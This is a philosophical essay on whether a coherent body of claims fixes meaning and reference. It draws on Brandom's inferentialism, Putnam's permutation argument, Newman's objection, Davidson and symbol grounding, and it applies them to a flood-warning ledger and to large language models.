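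James Garson argues that the trouble disappears if one starts from rules like Gentzen's. The elimination rule for "or" allows one to conclude D from "A or B" if D follows from A and from B. Suppose a valuation makes A and B false, and let D be some other false sentence. Garson counts the steps from A to D and from B to D as satisfied, because A and B are false. If "A or B" were true, the rule would then make D true as well, but D is false. So "A or B" must be false, as in the truth table.

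Brîncuș objects that an inferentialist should not read the rule this way. The rule is about whether one can derive D from A, and the falsity of A alone does not make D derivable. If one can derive D from each of A and B, and "A or B" is a theorem, then D is a theorem too, so the theorems-only valuation satisfies the rule. The objection seems right, since Garson's reading relies on truth values that the inferential rules were supposed to fix.

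Timothy Smiley and Ian Rumfitt proposed a different repair, which adds rules for denial to the rules for assertion. If +A stands for asserting A and −A for denying it, the new rules include these:

- From −A, infer +(not A), and from +(not A), infer −A.
- From −A and −B together, infer −(A or B).

We assume that asserting a sentence is correct when it is true and that denying it is correct when it is false. Under the theorems-only valuation, it is correct to deny p, so the first rule requires that it be correct to assert "not p", but "not p" is also false. The valuation breaks the second rule too, because it is correct to deny both p and "not p" but not to deny "p or not p". The valuation that makes everything true also fails, because "not p" is true but it is incorrect to deny p. Brîncuș agrees that rules of this kind restore the standard meaning of "or", as do rules that allow several conclusions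 at once.

The repair works, but it needs more than relations among asserted sentences. The ledger would need a way to mark a claim as denied, which OUT does not provide, and someone would have to connect denial with falsity.

Not everyone thinks the repair is needed. Koslow (2010), in *Carnap's Problem*, sides with Alonzo Church, who argued that the result gives no reason to revise classical logic. Haze (2018), in *A Note on Carnap's Result and the Connectives*, argues that classical rules do largely encode the meanings of the connectives, though not by singling out a set of valuations. That is a good answer for someone who identifies the meaning of "or" with its rules, but it is less help to someone who expects the rules to settle when a sentence is true. An operator who reads "the gauge is faulty or the bridge is closed" takes at least one of those things to be true.

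### Perception and action

People use "and" mostly in reasoning, but they usually apply "red" by looking. Brandom distinguishes three claims about how much inference contributes to the content of such concepts.

- Weak inferentialism: inferential role is necessary for conceptual content.
- Strong inferentialism: inferential role in a broad sense is sufficient for it.
- Hyperinferentialism: inferential role in a narrow sense is sufficient for it.

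The narrow sense of inferential role covers only relations among sentences. The broad sense also includes the circumstances in which people apply a word without inferring anything, as when they see something red, and the actions that follow directly from applying it. Brandom still calls this broader role inferential because anyone who uses the word endorses the step from those circumstances to those consequences.

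Relations among sentences would be enough to give a sentence its meaning only if hyperinferentialism were true, and Brandom does not accept hyperinferentialism for ordinary concepts. He endorses strong inferentialism, and he treats it as uncontroversial that conceptual content makes no sense apart from its relation to perceptual experience.

Brandom calls the missing connections entry and exit moves, following Sellars's entry and departure transitions. Someone who sees water at the top of the gauge and says "the river is above four metres" makes an entry move, from perception into language. Someone who concludes that she ought to lower the barrier, and lowers it, makes an exit move, from language into action. The ledger makes neither move, but the operator makes the entry move when she reads the gauge and types claim 1, and a driver makes the exit move when he reads the screen and turns round.

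This matters for the argument for sufficiency, because P1 says that understanding a claim includes being able to apply it. The ledger applied claim 3 by deriving that the ambulance could not use the bridge. A strong inferentialist would expect an agent that can apply "closed" to be able to recognise a closed bridge or stop at one, or at least to have other words that connect with perception and action in this way. If applying a claim requires this, P2 is false of the ledger.

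Adding a sensor and a motor, as in Kim's loop, would supply something like both moves. But a system can respond to the world without making a claim about it. Brandom mentions landmines and the pressure plates that open supermarket doors, which respond reliably but are aware of nothing. He thinks a response counts as a claim, with reasons and consequences, only within a social practice whose members keep score of one another's commitments.

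A hyperinferentialist could try to account for perception within language. For example, one can infer "Ann sees that the ball is red" from "the ball is in front of Ann", "the ball is red" and "the lighting is good". Inferences like this connect colour words with words for seeing, and a person blind from birth can master them and understand a good deal of what others say about colour. But she makes entry moves with many other words, such as "warm" and "loud". Her case suggests that a particular word can have meaning without entry moves of its own, but it doesn't show that a whole language can.

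### When beliefs change

If meaning comes from inferential role, nobody can have just one concept, because each concept gets its content from its relations to others. Brandom accepts this holism as a direct consequence of his approach. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore thought this holism made meaning far too unstable.

Suppose a sentence's total inferential role fixes its meaning. Engineers raise the bridge, and the operator withdraws claim 2. Claim 1 no longer leads to the conclusion that the bridge is closed, so its role and meaning have changed. If she says in the evening that the river was never above four metres, she has not contradicted what she typed in the morning, because the sentence meant something else then. Two people with different beliefs about the bridge could not disagree about the river either, since they would mean different things by "river".

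The objection is a particular problem for anyone who treats revision as a sign of understanding, because an agent that revises a claim must reject the same thing it earlier accepted. Freeman's S₂ corrects its view of lying only if "lying" keeps its meaning, but his first condition requires the system to register how meanings shift as new claims come in. If every revision changes what the words mean, S₂'s new claim is about something else and doesn't correct the old one.

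One reply is that only some inferences fix meaning. The step from "bachelor" to "unmarried" would help fix meaning, but the step from "river above four metres" to "bridge closed" would not. This reply needs a principled line between the two kinds of inference. W. V. Quine doubted that anyone could draw one, and Timothy Williamson has argued that no inference is essential to understanding a word.

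Brandom instead treats concepts as norms. A speaker who chooses to use the word "molybdenum" binds herself to rules about what follows from calling something molybdenum. She doesn't choose those rules, and they need not change when her opinions about the metal do. A chemist and a schoolboy can be bound by the same rules even though they would draw different conclusions.

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom adds that communicating means moving between perspectives. Suppose the operator tells a bus driver that the river is above four metres. The operator concludes that the bridge is closed, but the driver knows about the engineers and concludes only that the towpath is under water. He can still understand her if he can work out what the claim commits her to, given her other beliefs, and what it would commit him to, given his. They need not give the claim the same inferential role, as long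 as each can move between the two roles.

Together these replies answer much of the objection, but they do not support the claim that coherence is sufficient. If shared norms keep the meaning of "molybdenum" steady, a speaker's own commitments do not fix what she means, however well they fit together. Brandom goes further and says that the correct inferences for a word like "electron" depend on what electrons are like, and not only on which inferences people endorse. Navigation also requires an agent to keep another speaker's commitments separate from its own, and the ledger has only one list. A designer could add a list for each speaker, but the program would then have to work out what a claim means to each of them.

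### Do language models fit the theory?

Arai and Tsugawa argue that inferentialism describes large language models better than its rivals do. They treat models such as GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 as text-only systems. Nobody writes rules of logic into these models. They learn from huge numbers of sentences and can go from "apple" to "fruit" without a stored premise that all apples are fruits. That looks more like material inference than anything in the ledger, whose designer had to supply every such connection.

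The paper also points to how language models handle words like "it". Inferentialists explain reference partly through anaphora, the relation by which a word takes its reference from an earlier one. Language models have a mechanism called attention, which weights how much each word draws on the others. Arai and Tsugawa looked at how BERT, an older model, handles the sentence "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy" and found a strong link from "it" to "that" and "pig". This example shows a connection between words, and it comes from one sentence and one small part of one model.

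They imagine replacing every "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored" to show how little the world constrains such a model. The model would probably reproduce the false claim. They take this to support a theory on which meaning does not come from representing the world. The example also shows that a model could draw all the expected inferences from a false claim about apples and have no way to find the mistake except through more text.

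Arai and Tsugawa also use language models to answer another objection from Fodor and Lepore. The meaning of "brown cow" seems to depend only on the meanings of "brown" and "cow". But if people think that brown cows are dangerous, "brown cow" supports an inference to "dangerous" that neither word supports alone, so inferential role cannot be meaning. Arai and Tsugawa reply that models learn "all bachelors are unmarried" and "brown cows are dangerous" in the same way, without marking one as true by meaning and the other as true by fact. That may be true of models, but people treat the two sentences differently. Someone who meets a gentle brown cow changes her mind about brown cows, but if she hears of a married bachelor, she asks what the speaker means.

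Arai and Tsugawa make their most important concession in a footnote, where they accept that text-only models may fit hyperinferentialism but not strong inferentialism, because these models have no perceptual experience. They suggest that models that also take in other kinds of input could fit the strong version. They do not think this affects their analysis, but it matters a great deal for the sufficiency claim, because Brandom declines to hold hyperinferentialism.

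They also acknowledge other tensions between Brandom's theory and language models. The theory is about whole propositions, while a language model computes with continuous strings of numbers, and it is unclear whether anything in the model corresponds to a proposition. The theory defines names and predicates by the substitutions that preserve good inferences, but models do not identify them that way. It also gives assertion a privileged place among uses of language, and models show no obvious sign of treating an assertion differently from a greeting like "Yo!".

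Finally, Arai and Tsugawa do not say what would qualify a language model as a rational agent that uses concepts in reasoning. Brandom's account begins with agents who can undertake commitments and answer for them. A model's outputs may follow the inferential patterns that such agents produce, but that alone does not make the model one of them.

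## Whether a coherent structure fixes what its sentences are about

"The bridge is closed" has inferential connections to other sentences, but it is also about a bridge. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no body of connected claims, however large, settles which things its words stand for. He proved that one can change what the words of a language refer to without changing the truth value of any sentence.

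For the ledger, the question is whether its own structure adds anything to the derived aboutness that its words get from the operator.

### The permutation argument

An interpretation of a simple formal language has a domain, the collection of things the language is about. It assigns each name a thing in that domain and each predicate an extension, the set of things the predicate is true of. For a two-place predicate such as "crosses", the extension is a set of ordered pairs. "The bridge is closed" is true when the thing assigned to "the bridge" belongs to the extension of "is closed".

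A permutation π sends each thing in the domain to a thing in the domain, never sends two things to the same place, and leaves no place empty. It gives a second interpretation of the same language:

- A name that referred to d now refers to π(d).
- A predicate that was true of certain things is now true of their images under π, and of nothing else. If it held between d and e, it now holds between π(d) and π(e).

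Every sentence has the same truth value under both interpretations. The proof is by induction, which here means checking the simplest sentences first and then each way of building longer ones.

1. *Simple sentences.* Suppose "a is F" was true, so "a" referred to some d in the extension of F. Now "a" refers to π(d), which is in the new extension, and the sentence is still true. Suppose instead that it was false. Then d was not in the extension, and since π never sends two things to the same place, π(d) is not the image of anything that was. The sentence is still false. The same reasoning covers pairs, and sentences of the form "a is b".
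2. *Connectives.* The truth values of "not A", "A and B" and "if A then B" depend only on those of A and B. If A and B keep their truth values, so do the longer sentences.
3. *Quantifiers.* "Everything is F" was true if F was true of every d. In that case F is now true of every π(d), and because π leaves no place empty, that is everything in the domain. If F was false of some d, it is now false of π(d), and the sentence is still false. F can be a complex condition such as "x is closed and nothing crosses x", since steps 1 and 2 also show that a condition true of d before is true of π(d) afterwards. "Something is F" works in the same way.

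For a small example from the ledger, let the domain contain only the river, the bridge and the bus. Suppose the river is in flood and the operator has withdrawn claim 4. The ledger now holds claims 1 to 3, the designer's rule that nothing crosses a closed bridge, and the consequence that the bus does not cross the bridge today. The operator has also typed in "The bridge spans the river." Let π send the river to the bridge, the bridge to the bus, and the bus to the river.

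| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | After the permutation |
|---|---|---|
| "the river" | the river | the bridge |
| "the bridge" | the bridge | the bus |
| "the bus" | the bus | the river |
| "is above four metres" | true of the river | true of the bridge |
| "is closed" | true of the bridge | true of the bus |
| "spans" | holds from bridge to river | holds from bus to bridge |
| "crosses today" | holds of nothing | holds of nothing |

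"The bridge is closed" is now about the bus, and it is true because the bus is the only thing in the new extension of "is closed". The other claims are also true. Every justification record still holds, because modus ponens still leads from the same sentences to the same sentence. Three things can be ordered in six ways, so even this ledger has five alternatives to its ordinary interpretation, and it is exactly as coherent under each of them.

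A speaker who started with the new interpretation could call the ordinary one a trick, for the same reason that the new one may look like a trick to us. We can explain the new "is closed" only by saying that it applies to the images of closed things, and she would have to explain the ordinary "is closed" in the same way, using the reverse permutation.

McDermott's renaming test held only the ledger's inferences fixed. A designer who also made sure that the ledger's sentences were true exactly when they should be would still not exclude unwanted readings, because here reference varies while the words, inferences and truth values all stay the same. The repair for Carnap's odd valuations doesn't help either, because "or" and "not" have their usual truth tables throughout.

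A critic could still object that someone who understands claim 1 knows what would make it false, not only that it is true. Putnam therefore extended the construction to other possible situations. He defined "cat\*" and "mat\*" so that "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is true in exactly the situations in which "A cat is on a mat" is true. If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat\*" applies to cherries and "mat\*" to trees. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, they apply to cats and mats. If no cat is on a mat, they apply to cherries and quarks, which makes the new sentence false because no cherry is ever on a quark.

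In *The Limits of Realism*, Button (2013) discusses an objection by Vann McGee, who requires that a name refer to the same thing in every situation where that thing exists, and to nothing in other situations. Suppose "the bridge" always referred to the bus. In a situation where nobody had built the bus, the name would refer to nothing even though the bridge was standing. McGee's requirement excludes many permutations, but it still allows those that swap things that exist in exactly the same situations.

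As Button stresses, Putnam used the argument to reduce to absurdity the view that truth is a correspondence between words and a world wholly independent of them. He did not conclude that nobody can refer to bridges. People do refer to them, so either something besides the structure of their true sentences fixes reference, or the problem rests on a mistaken view of how words relate to the world.

### Newman's objection to Russell

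In 1927 Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the parts of the world we do not perceive. On his view, we know the pattern of the relations among things there, but not what those relations are. The mathematician Newman (1928) replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that such knowledge amounts to almost nothing.

Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that related members of the first are always paired with related members of the second. In Newman's example, some people in a group know each other, and a sheet of paper has a dot for each person and a line joining the dots of any two people who know each other. The group and the diagram have the same structure, even though a dot is nothing like a person and a line is nothing like knowing someone.

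The objection depends on the claim that any collection with the right number of members has relations with any structure one likes. Suppose the sheet has twelve dots. Take any twelve spoons, pair each with a dot, and let R hold between two spoons exactly when a line joins their dots. The spoons now have the structure of the twelve acquaintances with respect to R. It doesn't matter how the spoons are arranged, because on Russell's own definition any set of pairs counts as a relation. So to say that *some* relation among unperceived things has a given structure is to say only how many things there are. *Is Structure Not Enough* adds that we ought to discover facts about the external world by observation, whereas on Russell's view all we could still discover that way is how many things there are.

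Claim 1 cannot mean only that there is some way of assigning things and extensions to the ledger's words that makes its claims true. If that were all the ledger's claims meant, and the ledger also stored the claim that the river, the bridge and the bus are three different things, its whole contents would amount to the claim that there are at least three things. That would be true even in a drought, so an operator who typed claim 1 because the gauge had jammed would not have made a mistake, when in fact she would have.

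Newman considered the reply that Russell meant only real relations, not fictitious ones whose only property is that they hold between the things they hold between. For example, a fictitious relation might link an event named a to each of three others named α, β and γ. But the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" links the same events, and it is not fictitious in that sense. A defender might insist that the relation also be important, but if we know only which things two relations connect, we can't compare their importance. Newman concluded that Russell had to allow direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as being next to one another in space, time or causation.

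Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, thinks the objection has this force only on one reading of Russell. On that reading, a theory is only the claim that some relations exist that make it true, which reduces to a claim about how many objects there are. On the other, our knowledge singles out a particular structure, and is far from trivial because we know how the relations hold among objects, though not which objects they are. So even on Lutz's more charitable reading, structural knowledge leaves open what Putnam's permutations change.

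Fixing the meaning of a few words by observation helps somewhat. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) describes theories in which the observational words keep their meaning and only the theoretical words are left open. Such a theory has to get the observations right, but beyond that it constrains little more than the number of things that exist. If a designer connected a gauge to the ledger and fixed only the meaning of the ledger's sentences about readings, "river" could still stand for almost anything.

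### Larger structures, asymmetry and natural properties

Adding more sentences to the ledger would not fix what its sentences are about, because the proof already covers every sentence that can be formed in the language. Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, gets the same result for a theory that consists of all true sentences.

A better suggestion is that the structure has to be asymmetric, but even that does not settle what each word refers to. In an asymmetric structure, each thing has a role that nothing else shares. A ledger that holds exactly the same claims about each of a town's two bridges fails this test, because nothing in its structure distinguishes them. The three-object ledger passes, since only the river is above four metres, only the bridge is closed, and the bus is neither. Asymmetry means that a permutation cannot move anything without changing the extension of some predicate,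 but Putnam's construction moves the extensions along with the names. After the permutation, exactly one thing still satisfies "is closed", but it is the bus.

Asymmetry would help if something else had already fixed what the predicates apply to. If "is closed" must apply to closed things, and the bridge is the only closed thing according to the ledger, then "the bridge" can refer only to the bridge. This argument requires a reason to treat what the predicates apply to as fixed.

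In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis, who credited Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument, holds that most of the classes one can define are unsuitable for words to refer to. His example of an ill-assorted object is the sum of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Things and classes whose boundaries follow real similarities and differences in nature are more eligible to be what a word means. The fundamental properties of physics are the most eligible. Cats and puddles are less eligible, but they can be defined from those properties in far fewer steps than a random assortment can. On his account, the correct interpretation is the one that best balances making what speakers say true with giving their words eligible referents.

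Putnam imagines an interpretation on which "cat" applies to dogs and "dog" to cats. Dogs are as natural a class as cats, so these two words alone don't show what is wrong with the interpretation. But to keep the same sentences true, "barks" would have to apply to the cats paired with barking dogs, and "weighs ten kilos" to whatever is paired with things that weigh ten kilos. Those classes are less natural than the ordinary ones, so the ordinary interpretation should fit natural classes better across the whole language.

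Button complains that the view sounds like an article of faith, because nothing guarantees that one interpretation will be the most eligible, and it is unclear how anyone could find out how eligible a property is. Lewis accepted a little indeterminacy. For example, undetached parts of rabbits seem hardly less eligible than rabbits.

If Lewis is right, a large body of claims might be about the world even if the agent who holds them had never been in contact with the things they describe. Of the replies, this one is the most favourable to the view that coherence is enough. It does not help the ledger much, because the ledger holds so few claims that many natural interpretations would make them all true, including the earlier one about a feverish child and a match. With millions of claims, far fewer interpretations would fit. Even then, coherence would not be enough without the way nature divides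 into kinds. Lewis says explicitly that what we say and think does not settle what we refer to.

### "Just more theory"

Most people's first reply to Putnam is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Under the permuted interpretation, "river" refers to the bridge, but the river, not the bridge, moved the gauge and led the operator to type claim 1. An interpretation that ignores this connection is therefore wrong.

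Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory". Suppose the operator types "'River' refers to whatever causes people to use the word 'river'." If the domain includes words and people, the permutation also changes the extensions of "refers" and "causes", so the sentence stays true under the permuted interpretation and can't rule it out. Putnam argued that we can't use "causes" to give "refers" a definite meaning unless "causes" already stands for one definite relation.

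Lewis, following Michael Devitt, replied that this objection gets the constraint wrong. The constraint is that words must actually stand in the right causal relations to what they refer to, not that a theory of causation must come out true on the correct interpretation. A sceptic can go on asking how the word "causes" gets its reference, and any answer will use more words that the sceptic can question. Lewis thought the sceptic could win the debate this way without giving any reason to think that the constraint fails to hold.

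Lewis and Devitt seem to be right about this. Typing "The gauge is connected" into the ledger does not connect the gauge. That takes a cable, which works whether or not any sentence describes it. A defender of Putnam may still ask which causal relation matters, since the operator's keyboard is also a cause of claim 1. Button mentions this difficulty and adds that a causal constraint cannot help with things that have no effects, which many philosophers believe is true of numbers.

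The dispute between Putnam and Lewis makes little difference to the argument for sufficiency. If Putnam is right, no sentence a designer adds to the ledger will determine what the others are about. If Lewis is right, a relation to the world determines what they are about, and adding a description of that relation to the ledger is not enough.

Putnam's own solution may look more promising for a defender of coherence. He thought that speakers who have the full use of a language already have an interpretation of it: "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can." On his view, understanding a language consists in having ways of verifying its sentences, which a community may hold collectively and may change over time. Use would then fix reference, but the ledger can check only whether someone has entered the claim that the river is above four metres, not whether the claim is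 true. Putnam raised the same problem for psychologists who treat the brain as a computer with an inner language. If the brain understands that language only by having a program for using it, and the program refers only to what is inside the computer, it is unclear how the language could refer to anything outside.

### Word spaces and colour spaces

Large language models have far more structure than the ledger, and of a different kind. They represent words as vectors, long lists of numbers that can be treated as positions in a space with many dimensions. Training on text tends to place words with similar uses close together. If patterns of use reflect patterns in the world, the words should be arranged somewhat like the things they stand for.

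*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) reviews evidence that this happens in some areas. GPT-3's performance suggested that it had arranged colour words in nearly the same way as RGB colour space, which locates each colour by its amounts of red, green and blue. After researchers showed models how spatial words matched positions in a few simple grid worlds, the models could handle worlds they had not seen. Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 vision models trained only on images, and found precise linear mappings between their representation spaces. These spaces were more alike in larger models. Søgaard takes matches like these to show that a model's words can be grounded, or connected with what they are about, even if the model has no direct access to the world.

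The evidence is stronger than Newman's objection might suggest. The researchers compared closeness in GPT-3's space of colour words with closeness in colour space. Both relations existed before anyone compared them, so the comparison could have failed. It is trivial that *some* relation among colours has the structure of GPT-3's colour words, but Newman allowed that a claim about structure is informative when it concerns a definite relation, as this one does.

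The match also excludes most permutations. There are 39,916,800 ways to pair eleven colour words with eleven colours, and almost all of them would put words that are close together with colours that are far apart. If the relation of closeness stays fixed, then the more irregularly the colours are spaced, the fewer alternative pairings preserve the distances. If the colours were spaced evenly around a circle, one could rotate the pairing by one step without changing the distances.

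The match does not explain why that relation, rather than another, determines what the words are about. A word space that resembles colour space will also resemble the arrangement of codes in a paint catalogue, if the manufacturer numbered them by shade. It resembles the inner space of a vision model too, but "red" is not about a region inside a vision model. Resemblance is also symmetric, and nobody thinks that colours are about words. In the grid-world experiments, the models made impressive use of structure to extend connections between words and positions to new cases, but the researchers had supplied some of those connections as examples.

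It is also uncertain how closely the spaces should match. *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (2020) points out that, given enough data, the word spaces of different languages should have the same shape if languages reflect the world, but could differ if languages impose their own structure on how people think. Spanish, for instance, has one word, *dedo*, for both fingers and toes. The paper found that differences between languages could not by themselves explain why some pairs of word spaces are harder to match than others. A poor match is therefore weak evidence that a language divides up the world differently.

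All these results come from models of 2023 or earlier. If the effect of size has continued, newer models may match perceptual spaces more closely, but a closer match would leave the same question open. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the arrangement of GPT-3's colour words, it would match colour space just as well, yet few people would say that its points were about colours. GPT-3, unlike the generator, learned from text written by people who could see. If that is why its word "red" is about red, then the causal history connects the word with the colour, and the match is evidence of where the structure came from.

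## Whether meaning needs causal contact with the world

Philosophers have long objected that coherence alone does not connect a set of claims with the world. In 1934 Moritz Schlick complained that anyone who makes coherence the test of truth must count a consistent fairy tale as no less true than a historical report. A novelist could keep a ledger for an invented river, with a bridge, a bus and forty years of flood levels, and it might well contain fewer conflicts than the operator's ledger.

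One can take this as an objection about justification. Coherence is a relation among claims, so a body of claims could be coherent and have nothing to do with how things are. Laurence BonJour, who defended a coherence theory of justification in 1985, called this the isolation problem. He answered that coherence justifies beliefs about the world only under certain conditions. Many of those beliefs must simply occur to the believer, as when she looks up and finds herself thinking that the river is high. Her other beliefs must give her reason to trust beliefs of that kind, and the whole set must stay coherent as new ones arrive. The novelist's ledger doesn't meet these conditions, because it contains only what she decided to put there. BonJour later gave up the theory, but the dispute matters little here, since someone with poor grounds for a claim can still understand it.

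The objection is more serious when it concerns content. The novelist's sentences mean something because she learned "river" and "bridge" in the usual way. But if no word in a ledger had ever been connected with anything outside it, the ledger's sentences might not be about anything, in which case they would be neither true nor false. John McDowell, in *Mind and World* (1994), calls thought in this condition a "spinning in a void".

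### Davidson's argument from interpretation

McDowell was criticizing Donald Davidson, who argued in his 1983 essay "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" that most of the beliefs in a coherent set must be true. Davidson reached this conclusion by asking how anyone could find out what another person believes.

1. An interpreter who does not know a speaker's language must work out what she means and what she believes together. His evidence is which sentences she accepts, and what is going on around her when she accepts them.
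2. In the simplest cases, he must take a belief to be about whatever usually causes it. If she says "Der Fluss steigt" when the river in front of her is rising, he takes her to believe that the river is rising.
3. He must find her beliefs mostly consistent and, by his own lights, mostly true. Otherwise he would have no reason to credit her with these beliefs rather than others.
4. There is no more to what she means and believes than such an interpreter could learn if he had all the evidence.
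5. An interpreter who knew everything about the world would also find her mostly right by his own lights, and his lights are correct. So she is mostly right.

According to Davidson, a person's beliefs about a river can be mistaken on a foggy evening, but they can't nearly always be mistaken, because then nothing would make them beliefs about the river. Bueno (2005), in *Davison on Skepticism*, identifies two central claims in this answer to the sceptic: that the objects of a belief are its causes, and that beliefs are by nature mostly true.

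Despite the essay's title, its argument relies little on coherence. Only premise 2 connects beliefs to the world, and it assumes a believer whom rivers and other things regularly affect. The usual cause of an entry in the ledger is somebody pressing keys, so an interpreter who applied premise 2 strictly would have to conclude that the entries are about keys, if they are about anything. Davidson accepted that coherence alone cannot guarantee that a belief is true, and he later doubted whether he should have called his view a coherence theory.

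McDowell thought that causal contact with the world was not enough. Davidson held that only a belief can be a reason for another belief, so seeing the river causes the woman's belief without justifying it. McDowell objected that the world can then affect her beliefs but can't give her reasons for or against them, which makes it hard to see why they count as beliefs about the world. He considered a brain in a vat that gets all its signals from a computer. Under Davidson's method, the brain seems to have mostly true beliefs about the computer's electronic states. This would do little to reassure someone who fears she is such a brain, because it keeps her beliefs true by making her unsure what they are. McDowell's solution was to count experience itself as a reason for belief. He and Davidson disagree about what must be added to coherence, but neither thinks coherence among beliefs is enough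 by itself.

### Machines that have only text

Davidson (1990), in *Turing's test*, applied this way of thinking to a machine that communicates by typing. He objected that the judge can read the machine's answers but can't observe what in their shared world prompts them, so she has evidence that the machine has a syntax but none that it means anything. He did not share critics' common complaint that the test looks only at outward behaviour. He thought a creature needs a history of dealing with things and with other speakers in order to mean something.

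In 1987 Davidson told a story that shows how much weight he put on causal history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by chance, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and starts writing an article. Davidson denied that Swampman recognises the friends, since it has never met them, or that it means what he means by "house", since it did not learn the word from houses. If he was right, Swampman is a counterexample to the claim that coherence is sufficient for understanding, because whatever it has in place of beliefs is exactly as coherent as Davidson's beliefs were.

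Many people find this verdict hard to accept. Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, uses a similar duplicate, formed in a sandstorm, and agrees with Davidson that it can't think about Plato or water because it has had no causal connection with them. But Kuczynski argues that it can still think. Someone who dreams of a unicorn is thinking, although the dream is of nothing real. Having the concept of a leg requires knowing what legs do, and the duplicate of a man who knows this would presumably know it too. It would also be as good at mathematics as he is, and a duplicate of Einstein would not be stupid. To the objection that no proposition is available without causal contact, Kuczynski replies that intelligence must then consist in something other than handling propositions.

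The example of dreaming is weaker than it looks, since dreamers have encountered horses and horns while awake. The duplicate is a better example, and it suggests that causal contact matters more for some claims than for others, as one would expect if "and" gets its meaning from rules and "red" does not. But Kuczynski's intuitions concern a being with a human brain, and he leaves open whether Turing's machine thinks. Even on his account, a ledger without the right causal connections could not have thoughts about this river and this bridge, the subjects of all its claims.

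Putnam had reached a similar view of text-only machines in 1981. He imagined a Turing test for reference, in which a machine passes if its conversation convinces the judge that its words refer to things as ours do. He thought a machine without sensors or limbs might pass, yet would go on chatting about apples if every apple had vanished. His added premise is that words refer only if entry moves (from perception to words) and exit moves (from words to action) tie their use to things. He compared such talk to the track of an ant that happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill in the sand. Rapaport extends the comparison to language models, with the output as the track and the reader as the person who sees Churchill in it. Unlike the ant's track, however, a model's sentences about apples are not a coincidence, because the model would write different ones if people had written differently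 about apples.

In his 1990 paper on what he named the symbol grounding problem, Stevan Harnad argued that definitions alone cannot give symbols their meaning. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese, as a first language, from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more characters, so the learner never learns what any of them mean. A person who already has a language might eventually decipher the characters, but only by relying on words that already mean something to her. Harnad concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from an ability to pick out things by their effects on the senses. Other symbols can then be defined in terms of these. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "striped horse".

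In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller added a premise about learning. They took meaning to be a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate, and argued that a system can't learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it. In their example, two English speakers on separate islands talk by undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies and eventually takes one speaker's place. When the other speaker faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help. The example looks doubtful as a forecast about language models, since their training text includes plenty of advice about bears. But good advice wouldn't refute the premise, because the question was whether the advice means anything to the system that produces it.

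### Meaning within the network

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that much of meaning does not depend on reference. Many words are meaningful although they refer to nothing, and they argue that a concept's meaning comes from its role among a thinker's other internal states. The fact that a language model learned from text therefore does not settle whether it has meanings. One would have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. This view applies to internal states the theory that a sentence's inferential role gives its meaning, and it faces the same difficulty. A role may explain how "river" differs from "canal" without explaining why "river" is about rivers.

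Rapaport (2002), in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, tries to explain the link between words and the world using only relations inside the agent's own network. Semantics is usually defined as the study of relations between marks and what they stand for, and syntax as the study of relations among the marks. But when a woman sees a river, perception produces a percept in her brain. Her word "river" and that percept are both inside one system, so the connection between them is a relation among the system's own marks. Rapaport concludes that semantics of this kind is syntax, and that a machine that only manipulates marks could therefore have it.

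This account explains well how an agent could *use* the connection between a word and a thing, but it explains less well what makes the percept a percept of the river. If only the percept's place in the network makes it so, one can permute what the percept and the word stand for together without changing anything inside the agent. If the percept is of the river because the river produced it, the theory depends on causal contact. Either way, the account doesn't explain how words could refer to things for a system that has no percepts.

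### Borrowed reference

Most people who talk about Plato never met him. Saul Kripke argued that they can still refer to him because people who knew him passed his name to others, who passed it on. A speaker at the end of this chain refers to Plato even if most of what she believes about him is wrong. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggested in 2023 that language models' words might refer in the same way. The text a model learns from is more than shapes, because people produced it using words whose histories lead back to things. Likewise, the octopus in Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's thought experiment listens to two people talking about real coconuts and bears.

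Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, take this idea further and hold that training on the written record has put ChatGPT in causal contact with everything the record is about. They reject the requirement that a speaker be able to pick out a word's referent from a line-up, since ordinary speakers often can't. Sceptics object that a model only ever gets more text. Cappelen and Dever reply that being told something is a way of encountering a fact, and that our own contact with the world also goes through intermediaries, our sense organs. A critic might add that people can check what they hear by going to look. Cappelen and Dever answer that further testimony can settle doubts about testimony, and that nobody can compare evidence with the world without relying on other evidence.

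They rest their case on an observation rather than a theory of reference, because they consider all such theories controversial. We can observe that ChatGPT tells people that Paris is the capital of France, and they argue that a good theory has to explain how it manages to talk about Paris. They give this observation far more weight than anyone's reaction to a story about an octopus, because hundreds of millions of people have made it in real conversations.

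The number of conversations is weaker evidence of understanding if people would react the same way to a system that understood nothing. Rapaport describes a conversation between a user pretending to be Hamlet and Eliza, a 1960s program that matched patterns and returned stock replies. Near the end, Eliza repeated an earlier remark in a new place, and the user, struck by the combination, said that he had never thought of that. The exchange shows that people easily get the impression that they are meeting a mind, though it does not show that ChatGPT's users are wrong, since ChatGPT can do vastly more than Eliza. Cappelen and Dever therefore need more than that impression to persuade anyone who doubts it.

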